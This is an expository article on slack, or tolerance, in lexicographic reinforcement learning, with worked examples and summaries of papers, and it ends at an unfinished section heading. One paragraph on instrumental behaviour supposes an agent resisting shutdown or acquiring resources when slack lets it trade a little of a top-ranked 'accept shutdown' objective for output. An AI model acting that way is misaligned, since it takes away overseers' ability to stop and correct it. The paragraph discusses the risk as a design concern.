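# Slack in lexicographic reinforcement learning: how tolerance for near-optimal actions brings trade-offs back

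## Ranked objectives, thresholds and slack

Lexicographic reinforcement learning trains an agent on several objectives that its designer has ranked by importance. It is named after the way dictionaries order words, by first letter and then by second letter only among words that share the first. Similarly, the agent maximises its top objective and uses a lower objective only to choose between courses of action that do equally well on every objective above it. This ranking suits goals that people find hard to weigh on one scale. For example, a self-driving car should avoid collisions first and save time second, and few designers would want to say how many minutes a collision is worth.

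Practical algorithms seldom apply the order strictly. They treat any action that is close enough to the best on a higher objective as tied with the best, then use the lower objectives to choose among the remaining actions. Researchers call the permitted shortfall slack, or tolerance. Slack allows a small loss on a higher objective in exchange for a gain on a lower one, which a ranking is supposed to rule out.

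### The decision model

Most work in the field starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. Transition probabilities then determine the next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. With several objectives, it receives one reward for each. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every state.

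The value of a policy, J, is the expected total reward of following it from the start. A Q-value is the expected total reward of taking one action in one state and continuing from there. Both totals usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Each objective has its own values and Q-values, so a steering action might have one Q-value for safety and another for speed.

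The agent has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The estimates can approach the true Q-values over a long training run, but training is finite, so every estimate carries some error.

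### The strict ranking

Under a strict ranking of objectives, the agent chooses an action by repeated filtering. It first keeps only the actions with the highest Q-value on the top objective. Among those, it keeps only the ones with the highest Q-value on the next objective, and so on down the list.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an autonomous taxi that must pick up a customer on a road where stopping is illegal. The taxi can stop at once, for an expected reward of 100 and one violation. It can drive to a nearby parking spot at 70 kph, for a reward of 80 and one violation (speeding). Or it can drive there legally, at 50 kph for a reward of 60 or at 30 kph for a reward of 40. Avoiding violations ranks first, so the first filter keeps the two legal speeds, and the second, which maximizes reward, keeps only 50 kph.

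The size of the reward for stopping does not affect this choice. If the fare were worth a million, the taxi would still drive on to the parking spot. With a weighted sum, a larger reward can change the choice. If the penalty is 50 per violation, stopping at once scores 50 and loses to the legal drive, which scores 60, but it wins if the reward for stopping rises to 120. Alcaraz advises against penalties because no fixed penalty is sure to be large enough if rewards have no upper limit. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent maximises a plain sum, a low-priority task with large enough rewards can override a high-priority one.

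A strict ranking of objectives violates the continuity axiom of decision theory, which says that if someone prefers p to q and q to r, then some lottery between p and r is exactly as good as q. Take three outcomes scored on safety and output, with safety ranked first: p is (10, 20), q is (10, 0) and r is (0, 0). A lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise has an expected safety of 10α. For every α below 1, this is less than q's safety of 10, so the agent prefers q, however small the chance of r and however large the output in p. At α = 1 the lottery is simply p, which the agent prefers to q, so no value of α makes the agent indifferent.

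Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, model safety with a jump of this kind, positing an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. They also set out what follows from dropping the continuity axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy continuity and three other axioms of consistent choice acts as if maximising the expectation of a single utility number. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, each outcome has a list of utility numbers, and the person compares the lists in lexicographic order. So a strict ranking can be consistent without an exchange rate between its objectives. Hausner's result does not by itself show that a ranking with slack is consistent.

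### Why designers loosen the ranking

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998), which brought ranked objectives with thresholds into reinforcement learning, noted that lower-ranked criteria are useful only if the main problem has more than one solution. With learned values it almost never does. Suppose two actions are equally safe, with a true Q-value of 1 each, but the agent estimates them at 0.999 and 0.998 (the figures are Alcaraz's). A strict filter discards the second action. If that action was much better on output, the agent loses output because of an estimation error and gains no safety.

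*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns each lower objective's Q-values by looking ahead only to actions that the higher objectives' filters have kept. If the tolerance shrinks towards zero faster than the Q-value estimates settle, the algorithm may wrongly class one of two tied actions as inferior and exclude it from the calculation for every lower objective. The paper therefore requires a tolerance above zero.

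Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint, make the difficulty worse, because there is usually one best action surrounded by others that are nearly as good. Rietz and colleagues therefore chose a training method that finds as many near-optimal actions as possible, to leave more options for lower-priority tasks.

The reasons for slack so far concern error, and they would disappear if agents knew the true Q-values. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, find a strict order too rigid even as a statement of what people want, since it forbids taking a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. Their main example is a car that can drive itself only on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner should prefer those roads, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first,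 perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more of the roads on which the driver can rest. Better estimates would not remove this reason for slack, because the driver is willing to arrive a little later.

### Thresholds and two kinds of slack

Papers use at least three devices to loosen a ranking, and the vocabulary often hides the differences.

A fixed threshold is a level of an objective above which all values count as equal. Gábor and colleagues introduced it with the example of a hungry ass between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The ass needs a critical amount of food to survive, and beyond that it would like to lose as few plates as possible. They capped the food score at the critical amount, so every policy that keeps the ass alive gets the same food score, and the number of stolen plates decides among those policies.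 The comparison uses min(τ, value), where τ is the threshold. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea back to hierarchical criteria that Waltz proposed for optimisation in general.

A threshold that the agent can reach works much like the limit in a constrained MDP, where the agent maximises one objective while keeping others above set levels. If the agent cannot reach the threshold, the constrained MDP has no solution, whereas under a thresholded ranking the agent still improves the top objective as far as it can.

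Slack is a permitted distance from the best attainable value. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a journey, where "in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. A designer can set slack without knowing what level is attainable, but then has to accept whatever level the best option determines.

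Whole-policy slack, δ, applies once, to the policy's value from the starting state. The designer finds the highest J that any policy achieves on the top objective, admits every policy within δ of it, and picks the admitted policy that does best on the next objective. Skalse and colleagues define approximate optimality this way. Rietz and colleagues start from the same definition but consider the set of admissible policies impractical to compute, so they test single actions instead.

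That test is per-decision slack, η. In each state, the agent finds the highest Q-value on the top objective and keeps every action with a Q-value within η of it. It repeats this filter for each lower objective, then chooses from the remaining actions. Most working algorithms take this form. For example, the planner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) solves the objectives one layer at a time and passes only the actions within a small tolerance of the best to the next layer.

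Li and Czarnecki replaced the threshold with per-decision slack because the 1998 method is sensitive to small errors in a neural network. It learns values already cut off at the threshold, and these errors can push them below it. In their driving task, a collision carries a penalty of 1. With a threshold of −0.5 and γ = 0.99, their formula implies that an underestimate of about 0.005 is enough to distort the training target for a perfectly safe action. They instead let the cut-off move with the best learned Q-value, but still called the method "thresholded". The symbol τ is similarly ambiguous, meaning a fixed threshold in Tercan and Prabhu's paper and a per-decision slack in that of Skalse and colleagues.

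Thresholds and slack are both awkward to set because they are in units of reward. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods for requiring users to know the scale of the rewards in advance and tune repeatedly. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a proportion of the best Q-value. Alcaraz suggests a percentage of the gap between the best and worst Q-values in the state. Under this rule, lowering the worst Q-value oddly increases the tolerance for all the other actions.

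### One choice under different rules

Suppose an agent makes a single decision, ranks safety above output and knows all scores exactly. Option A scores (10, 0) for safety and output, B scores (9.5, 5) and C scores (8, 20).

Under a strict ranking, the agent chooses A, the safest option. With slack 1, it keeps A and B, which score at least 9 on safety, and chooses B for its higher output. With slack 2, the cut-off falls to 8, so C also qualifies and the agent chooses it. With a fixed threshold of 9, A and B both count as 9 on safety while C stays at 8, so the agent chooses B.

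With these three options, slack 1 and a threshold of 9 look like the same rule. We can now add a fourth option, D, which scores (12, 0).

| Rule | Choice from A, B, C | Choice from A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | A | D |
| Slack 1 | B | D |
| Slack 2 | C | A or D, tied on output |
| Threshold of 9 | B | B |

The best safety score has risen to 12, so slack 1 now requires a score of at least 11, and only D qualifies. The threshold is unchanged, A, B and D all meet it, and B still has the most output. With slack 2 the cut-off is now 10, so A and D both qualify, and they tie because both have an output of 0. An agent that breaks ties at random, as in the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, would choose A half the time, although D is safer and no worse in any other respect.

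Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the safety score means. If nothing further can go wrong once the score reaches 9, D's extra safety has no value and the threshold is appropriate. But a rule that chooses a 9.5 over a 12 gives up a large improvement if every point of safety matters. If every option scores below 9, the threshold rule reduces to a strict ranking, while a slack of 1 still admits any option within a point of the best.

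Whole-policy and per-decision slack are equivalent when the agent makes only one decision, but they differ once it makes two. Suppose it chooses from A, B and C twice and the scores add up, so that the highest possible safety total is 20. Whole-policy slack of 2 requires a safety total of at least 18, so the agent's best plan is to take C once and A once, for a total of (18, 20). Per-decision slack of 2 allows C both times, so the agent ends with (16, 40) and gives up 4 points of safety, twice the specified slack.

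Whole-policy slack allows large losses in states the agent seldom reaches, because J averages over all possible runs. For example, a loss of 100 that occurs in one run out of a hundred uses only 1 unit of slack.

Wray and colleagues connect the two kinds of slack by having the designer choose δ and then setting η = (1 − γ)δ, which guards against the worst case, where the agent loses the full η at every step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 2, the per-decision slack is only 0.02, and an agent repeatedly choosing among A, B and C would pick A every time.

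### Instrumental behaviour and three views of slack

Some acts, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal. When an agent performs them for this reason and not for their own sake, they are called instrumental behaviour. Shakerinava and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 warning that maximising reward without bound may produce dangerous drives of this sort. Ranking the agent's objectives looks like one possible restraint. If accepting shutdown ranks strictly above output, no amount of output can justify even a slight increase in the chance of resisting. With slack, the ranking may no longer prevent this, because the agent can accept some loss on the top objective to do better on the lower one.

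How serious that is depends on how one interprets slack. Three interpretations lead to quite different judgments of the move from A to B under slack 1.

On the first view, slack is a margin for estimation error. It should be just large enough that actions count as tied when only noise separates their estimated values. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a strictly optimal policy when the slack is smaller than every real difference between actions. By this standard, a slack of 1 is a mistake in the example, because A really is safer than B.

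Others treat slack as a total loss in the higher-ranked objective that the designer chooses to allow, as Wray and colleagues do in their example of an alert driver. On this view, giving up half a point of safety for five units of output is a legitimate trade, and the ranking still limits the total loss of safety.

The third view is that slack turns the ranking into a trade-off. The rate of that trade-off, called the shadow price, is the amount the lower objective gains for one more unit of slack on the higher one. In the example, the first unit of slack gains 5 units of output and the second gains 15. A designer who sets the slack accepts these rates, even without looking at them. The rule also sets no minimum gain, so if B had offered an output of 0.01 instead of 5, the agent with slack 1 would still have given up the same half point of safety to get it.

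## The view that slack is a margin for estimation error

On the error-margin view, slack in lexicographic reinforcement learning lets the algorithm treat equally good actions as tied when noise makes their estimated values differ, without changing the ranking of objectives. Programmers usually compare decimal numbers in a similar way, counting two as equal if they differ by less than some tiny amount, because rounding can separate values that should be the same. Skalse and colleagues provide the best support for this view. They present a learning algorithm with slack and prove that, under certain conditions, it reaches a policy that is optimal under the strict ranking.

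Options A, B and C from the earlier example score (10, 0), (9.5, 5) and (8, 20) on safety and output. A fourth option, E, scores (10, 3). A strict ranking favours E, which is as safe as A and has more output. But if the agent estimates A's safety at 10.02 and E's at 9.97, then without slack it discards E, chooses A and loses 3 units of output because of estimation error. With a slack of 0.1 it keeps both and chooses E, while B is excluded because it is about half a point behind on safety. Any slack from 0.1 to 0.4 leads to the same choice. With a slack of 1, the agent also keeps B and chooses it for its higher output, which gives up half a point of true safety.

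### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm extends Q-learning and keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. Training repeats four steps:

1. In the current state, the agent filters the actions with per-decision slack η, one objective at a time from the top of the ranking down.
2. It picks at random among the actions that are left. Now and then it tries an arbitrary action instead, to keep learning about actions it would otherwise avoid.
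3. It observes the next state, s′, and receives one reward for each objective.
4. In every table, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken.

For objective i, the update is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)],

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. This is ordinary Q-learning except for the maximum. For the top objective, the maximum covers all actions a′ available in s′. For the second objective, it covers only the actions that pass the top objective's filter in s′, and for the third only those that pass both filters above it.

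The taxi from the previous section shows why this restriction matters. Suppose one road leads to the place where the taxi can stop illegally for a reward of 100 or drive on legally for 60, and another leads to a customer it can pick up legally for 70. With γ = 0.9, an unrestricted update gives the first road a value of 90 and the second a value of 63. The taxi takes the first road, but its filter rules out the illegal stop, so it earns 60. The restricted update gives the first road a value of 54, so the taxi takes the second and earns 70.

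The top objective's Q-values are calculated as if the agent will take the best action for that objective at every later step. This is correct if η admits only true ties, but if η also admits worse actions, the agent will sometimes take them, and the Q-values will be too optimistic. Tercan and Prabhu trace some of the failures of slack to this optimism.

Alcaraz uses a similar filter but allows a different slack for each objective and sets the last objective's slack to zero, since no lower objective could benefit from it.

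### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues gives five conditions under which the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats under the strict ranking. Four of them come from the standard theory of Q-learning:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually reaches a state where the task ends.
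- For each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

A learning rate of 1/n on the nth try satisfies the last of these, since the sum of the rates, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit while the sum of their squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below 2. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, because the sum of the rates for an action in a given state grows only when the agent tries that action there.

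Condition 5 requires the slack to be above zero and smaller than every gap between the Q-values of different actions, in every state and for every objective.

These conditions are enough because each objective's table converges in turn, starting with the top one. The top objective's table converges to the true Q-values, as in ordinary Q-learning. Its estimates eventually become accurate enough that those for tied actions always fall within η of each other and those for unequal actions never do. From then on, the top filter keeps exactly the best actions, so the second objective is learned in an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and its table converges too. The same argument applies to each objective below.

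This is an advantage over thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the Bellman equation, the recursive formula behind Q-learning, does not hold for rankings with thresholds, so Q-learning loses its usual guarantee. Under condition 5 the equation still holds, one objective at a time. The final policy also gives up nothing on the top objective, however much a lower one would gain.

### How small the slack has to be

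Read literally, condition 5 can't be met when two actions tie exactly, because the gap between them is zero and the slack would have to be both above and below zero. The theorem would then cover only problems without ties, in which the top objective determines every choice and the lower ones have no effect. Skalse and colleagues presumably meant the smallest gap between actions with unequal Q-values. In the example with A, B, C and E, that gap is 0.5, so any positive slack below 0.5 meets the condition.

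Even on this reading, they call the condition strong and acknowledge that designers generally cannot know in advance whether it holds. The gaps depend on the true Q-values, which the agent is still trying to learn.

In some problems, the gap is easy to see. The taxi's two legal speeds involve no violations and its other options involve one each, so any slack below 1 separates the legal speeds from the rest. But if an action raises the probability of a violation by one in a thousand, the gap is only about 0.001.

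Gaps in value between actions also shrink with distance from the goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.99, and each move takes it one step closer or one step further away. One step from the goal, the two moves differ in value by about 0.02. At 101 steps the difference is about 0.007, and at 1,001 steps it is less than a millionth. A single slack for all states has to be smaller than the smallest of these gaps, even if the robot rarely goes that far from the goal.

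The slack η must be large enough to cover the noise in the estimates. If each estimate may be wrong by up to e, two tied actions can appear 2e apart, so η must be at least 2e. An action that is truly worse by a gap g may appear only g − 2e worse, so η must be smaller than that to exclude it. Both requirements can hold only if g is greater than 4e; otherwise, no choice of slack reliably separates noise from real differences. For a gap of 0.5, the error must stay below 0.125. If single observations vary with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average falls to that level after 64 observations. For a gap of 0.005, the equivalent reduction takes 640,000 observations.

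Setting slack as a percentage does not solve this, because the best Q-value can't be used to infer how close the next one is. In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues set slack between 0.1% and 5% of the best Q-value. In the example with A and B, 5% would be 0.5, exactly enough to admit B.

A designer could instead retrain the agent with half the slack and see whether its choices change. If they do, at least one of the two values was too large or too small to serve as an error margin. Unchanged choices would be only weak evidence that the slack is right, because slacks of 1.4 and 0.7 both lead to B and both are too large.

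### Guarantees when the slack is larger

Proposition 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers only the top two objectives, in the case where η is positive and may exceed some of the gaps. The final policy's value on the top objective is at most η/(1 − γ) below the best attainable, a limit that can be far larger than η. The proposition also limits the loss on the second objective relative to a policy that is optimal under the strict ranking.

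The second objective has this protection because slack on the top objective only adds options. Every action that is truly best for the top objective still passes the filter, so the strictly optimal policy remains available. The agent can therefore do at least as well on the second objective as it would under strict ordering, apart from any slack it applies to that objective.

This reasoning fails when there is a third objective. Suppose an agent ranks safety, then output, then comfort. Option X scores (10, 0, 100) and option Y scores (9.5, 5, 0). A strict ranking chooses X. With a slack of 1, both options pass the safety filter, but X is then eliminated because its output is 5 lower than Y's. The agent chooses Y, so comfort drops from 100 to 0.

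Making the slack small does not make this loss small. If Y scored 9.999 on safety, a slack of 0.002 would give the same result. X's comfort score could also be a million instead of 100. The slack alone therefore does not limit the loss on the third objective or those below it, and Skalse and colleagues do not claim that it does.

How much this matters depends on which objectives lack a guarantee. *LPPG-RL* describes a lane-changing car that ranks collision avoidance first, lane keeping second and speed third. Only speed would lack a guarantee in this example, but if the designer inserted another safety rule in third place, that rule would lack one too.

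### Letting the slack shrink

Without knowing the gaps, the designer could start with a generous slack and reduce it during training so that it eventually falls below every gap. However, the slack can shrink faster than the estimates settle.

If two actions are equally safe and each observation of their safety has a standard deviation of 1, their observed averages after n tries of each typically differ by about 1.4/√n. The table compares this difference with two schedules for the slack.

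| Tries of each action (n) | Typical difference between the tied estimates | Slack of 1/n | Slack of 1/n^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

With a slack of 1/n, more training makes the problem worse, because both actions pass the filter only about 6% of the time after 100 tries and about 0.6% after 10,000. The agent keeps discarding one of two equally good actions, and chance determines which. Whenever it discards the one with more output, the updates for output in earlier states use the wrong value.

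The slower schedule keeps both actions about 97% of the time after 100 tries and almost always after 10,000. Its slack also eventually falls below any real gap between the actions, but this may take a long time. The slack falls to 0.5 after 16 tries but to 0.005 only after 1.6 billion, and until then the agent may treat a slightly less safe action as tied. With many states, errors in later states also affect the estimates for earlier ones, so a schedule that is slow enough for one problem may be too fast for another.

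Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, measure how uncertain each estimate is instead of fixing a schedule in advance. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action. If the estimate for any remaining action is more uncertain than the current limit allows, the agent tries that action. Otherwise it filters the actions with a slack proportional to the limit, halves the limit and checks again.

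The reason their slack is wider for lower objectives also explains the trouble with the third objective. Suppose again that every estimate is within e of the truth. The top filter needs a slack of 2e to guarantee that the best action passes, but other actions that pass may truly be up to 4e worse. If a lower objective can gain at most λ for each unit lost on a higher one, such an action may beat the strictly optimal action on the second objective by up to 4λe. To guarantee that the optimal action passes, the second filter therefore needs a slack of 2e + 4λe, and the third needs 2e + 4λe + 4λ²e. With λ = 10, the three slacks are 2e, 42e and 442e.

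With these margins, Xue and colleagues prove that, for every objective, the total shortfall from a lexicographically optimal policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The bound for the second objective is 1 + λ times the bound for the top one, and the bound for the third is 1 + λ + λ² times as large as the top one's. With λ = 10, these factors are 11 and 111.

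However, the designer must supply λ. For A, B and C it is 10, because B gives up half a point of safety for 5 units of output and C gives up two points for 20. Adding an option that scores (9.999, 5) would raise it to 5,000. Very small gaps therefore remain a problem, though they now weaken the guarantee gradually instead of removing it. The error-margin view's most complete guarantee also requires a limit on the exchange rate between objectives, which is a little awkward because avoiding exchange rates was a reason for ranking them. Still, the agent uses λ only to size its margins, and these shrink as the estimates improve.

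### A return to the strict ranking

Tercan and Prabhu do not dispute Theorem 1. They reply that such small slack avoids the problems of a loosened ranking by going back to the strict one. The agent is not allowed to accept any real loss on a more important objective, so the theorem does not help a designer who wants the agent to accept some.

The planner for Wray and colleagues' alert driver is such a case. Condition 5 protects the ranking by limiting the planner to routes that are exactly tied for the shortest time, even though the driver is willing to arrive a little later.

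This is hardly an objection for a designer who wanted a strict ranking. The error-margin view is right about slack that stays below the real gaps, and Theorem 1 explains why. But the argument does not apply to an agent with larger slack, even if its designer introduced the slack only to deal with noise.

If slack is only a numerical aid, designers may also be able to do without it. The planner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* accepts a slack of zero. *LPPG-RL* sets it to zero by default and raises it only in specific cases. Its algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters directly instead of filtering actions, and each adjustment must satisfy gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ for every higher-priority objective i, where d is the direction of the adjustment, gᵢ is the gradient (the direction in which objective i improves fastest) and εᵢ is the slack. With εᵢ = 0,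 the adjustment may not point in a direction that worsens any higher-priority objective.

Zero slack in this sense does not guarantee zero loss. As Tercan and Prabhu explain, a direction can be level at the starting point and still lead downhill, because real steps have a finite size. Suppose the top objective is −x² − y² and the policy is at x = 1, y = 0. Moving along y is level at that point, but a step of 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.01. The convergence theorem in *LPPG-RL* handles this by limiting the step size, but the limit falls to zero when the direction d is exactly level for a higher objective, which is common when objectives conflict.

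Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm requires d to point slightly uphill for the higher objectives, by an angle the designer chooses. The small gain helps offset the loss from a finite step. This is also a margin for error, but it favours the higher objective, whereas slack favours the lower one.

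## The view that slack is a budget the designer chooses to spend

On the budget view, slack is the amount of a higher objective that a designer is willing to give up for lower ones. Suppose one plan costs $1,000 and has a 1% risk of failure, while another costs $100 and has a 1.01% risk. An agent that strictly ranks risk above cost chooses the expensive plan, however large the difference in cost. A designer can judge both risks correctly and still prefer the cheap plan, because they think saving $900 is worth an extra 0.01 percentage points of risk.

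The right amount of slack can also depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues give the example of a factory that puts quality first, with no slack, at critical stages of production. At less important stages, the factory puts cost first but accepts a somewhat higher cost to save time or improve quality.

In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) consider exact ties highly unlikely in planning too, so without slack the top objective would often determine the whole policy. The 2024 thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that each objective in a strict order severely restricts the policies left for the next, so strict ordering does not scale to many conflicting objectives.

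### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray and colleagues build these preferences into a lexicographic MDP. It has a reward and a slack δ for each objective and divides the states into groups, each with its own order of objectives. In their driving example, states with an alert driver form one group and those with a tired driver form another.

Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so it plans a policy instead of learning one by trial and error:

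1. Take one group of states and the first objective in that group's order.
2. Recompute the value of each state in the group from the best available action's reward and the discounted values of the states that may follow. Repeat until the values settle, holding the values in all other groups fixed.
3. In each state, discard every action whose Q-value is more than η below the best, where η = (1 − γ)δ.
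4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next objective, using only the remaining actions.
5. Do the same for the other groups, then go through all the groups again until no value changes.

Wray and colleagues prove that this process settles if the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. The driving example fits this assumption well because its only random event is that an alert driver may become tired, which lets the planner solve the tired group first.

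Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, warn that policies made for contexts with different orderings of objectives can conflict when a planner combines them. For example, the highway policy might send a car into the city while the city policy sends it back to the highway, so that it never reaches its destination. Their planner checks whether the goal is reachable from every state. If it isn't, the planner recomputes the policy for the less important contexts while keeping the actions for the more important ones fixed.

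### The driving study

Wray and colleagues tested their algorithm on real road maps of parts of ten US cities. The planner chooses a road at each intersection and decides whether to turn on autonomous driving, which is possible only where the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1.

The time cost is the number of seconds on the road, plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turns and other delays. The fatigue cost is also proportional to driving time, but it is close to zero unless a tired driver is steering manually. As before, time ranks first for an alert driver and fatigue for a tired one. The planner may add up to 10 seconds to the expected travel time to make more use of roads where the car can drive itself.

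On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the planner gave the alert driver a fairly direct route and the tired driver a longer one on which the car could drive itself. The designers wanted this behaviour, but the change in the order of objectives could explain it without any slack. The study does not compare these routes with routes planned under zero slack.

In the study's ten cities, lexicographic value iteration took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum of the two costs. New York was the slowest, taking about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics processor. Planning with slack is therefore practical, at least on maps with a few thousand states.

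In Wray and Zilberstein's version of the problem, the car cannot be sure whether the driver is tired, because its sensor is right only 75% of the time. The planner works with probabilities of tiredness and calculates values only for a sample of them, which introduces an approximation error. The per-decision slack becomes

η = max{0, (1 − γ)δ − e},

where e is a bound on the error from one step of planning. The error thus uses up part of the budget, and only the remainder is available for deliberate trade-offs. If e is larger than (1 − γ)δ, the slack falls to zero, and the error alone may cause a loss greater than δ.

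### One budget for the whole policy

The driver's 10 seconds apply to the whole journey, but lexicographic value iteration enforces them one intersection at a time. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed a more direct method in 2015, which treats the problem as a series of constrained MDPs. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, describe the procedure for costs, which the agent tries to minimise:

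1. Find the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves on the first objective.
2. Add δ₁ to this cost and make the result an upper limit for all later steps.
3. Among the policies within that limit, find the lowest expected cost on the second objective. Add δ₂ and make the result a second limit.
4. Continue down the ranking, keeping all earlier limits. The policy that is best on the last objective is the answer.

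Suppose a driver ranks travel time first, manual driving second and fuel third, with a slack of 10 seconds on each of the first two.

| Route | Travel time (seconds) | Manual driving (seconds) | Fuel (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Avenue | 610 | 120 | 1.0 |
| Ring road | 609 | 128 | 0.8 |
| Highway | 640 | 0 | 1.2 |

The shortest time is 600 seconds, so the limit is 610, which rules out the highway. Of the other three routes, the avenue has the least manual driving, at 120 seconds. The second limit is therefore 130, which rules out the direct route. The ring road uses less fuel than the avenue, so the planner chooses the ring road.

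An ordinary constrained MDP might have no solution here. If the driver asked for at most 610 seconds of travel and at most 100 seconds of manual driving, no route would qualify, and choosing between routes at random would not help. The series of problems avoids this because each limit is set at or above a cost that some policy has already achieved within all the earlier limits. That policy also meets the new limit, so the next step always has at least one policy available.

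Miura and colleagues prove this for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, under two assumptions. Some policy must be certain to reach the goal from every state, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite expected penalty on the first objective. The second assumption holds when the first objective is to minimize travel time, but not when it is to minimize collisions, because a car that stays parked forever never collides. The guarantee therefore does not cover a car that ranks collision avoidance first, unless its designer adds a penalty for standing still.

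The whole-policy method used to require a lot of computation. Its standard form is a linear program with a variable for every action in every state, equal to the expected number of times the agent takes that action there. Miura and colleagues replaced it with a search that examines only states that look relevant. On one set of 30 search-and-rescue problems with about 88 million states each, the linear program solved none within one hour and 2 GB of memory. The best version of the search solved 28 with a slack of 0.1, and generated about 3,300 states on average. Both methods require the transition probabilities.

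### How per-decision filtering can waste the budget

With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10 seconds, lexicographic value iteration allows a loss of only 0.1 seconds per decision. If the four routes in the table separate at a single intersection, the avenue and the ring road are several seconds slower than the direct route even after discounting. The filter discards both, so the driver has to steer for 300 seconds, even though the 10-second budget would have allowed a route that avoids most of that steering.

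The resulting loss on the lower objective can be arbitrarily large. If the second objective were to avoid tolls, for example, the filter would choose the direct route no matter how much more it cost than the avenue. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with the general result that per-decision filtering can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the budget.

Increasing η to 10 seconds would allow the avenue and the ring road but remove the guarantee that the whole journey stays within 10 seconds of the fastest. Tercan and Prabhu think slacks that preserve the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want, and they cite a claim that the algorithm can still be useful with larger ones. In Miura and colleagues' car-racing tests, per-decision filtering and the whole-policy method often gave similar values, so the worst case may not be typical.

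### Budgets on a graph of objectives

Designers do not always have a complete ranking of their objectives. In a topological MDP, the objectives form a graph, and an arrow from one objective to another means the first takes priority over the second. Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, assign each arrow its own slack, which they also call a budget. This slack limits how much the first objective may lose to benefit the second.

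The agent works through the graph in the direction of the arrows, and its final policy must respect every budget. A single chain of arrows is a ranking with slack. If several objectives each have an arrow to the same final objective and no order among themselves, the model is a constrained MDP.

A chain of objectives always has a solution, but other graphs may not. For example, a household robot might have to monitor a room and stay out of it, with neither objective ranked above the other. If both budgets are small, no path satisfies both. This fits the paper's claim that topological MDPs generalise only those constrained MDPs that have a solution.

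To train neural networks on such graphs, Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the lower objective's reward:

β · max{0, loss − η},

where the loss is how far the action's Q-value on the higher objective falls below the best. A loss within the budget costs nothing. Beyond the budget, β must be large enough that no gain on the lower objective makes the action worthwhile.

They tested this on a robot that earned a point for each time step in a room it should monitor, and lost a point for each step in a forbidden region and for each step before it reached its goal. In a real home, with monitoring ranked first, avoidance second and no slack, the robot entered the forbidden region to get to the monitored room. With a slack of 100 on monitoring, it stayed out of the region. That slack equals a hundred time steps of monitoring, and because the algorithm applies it at every decision,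 the total loss could be larger.

### Tolerance as a dial for robustness

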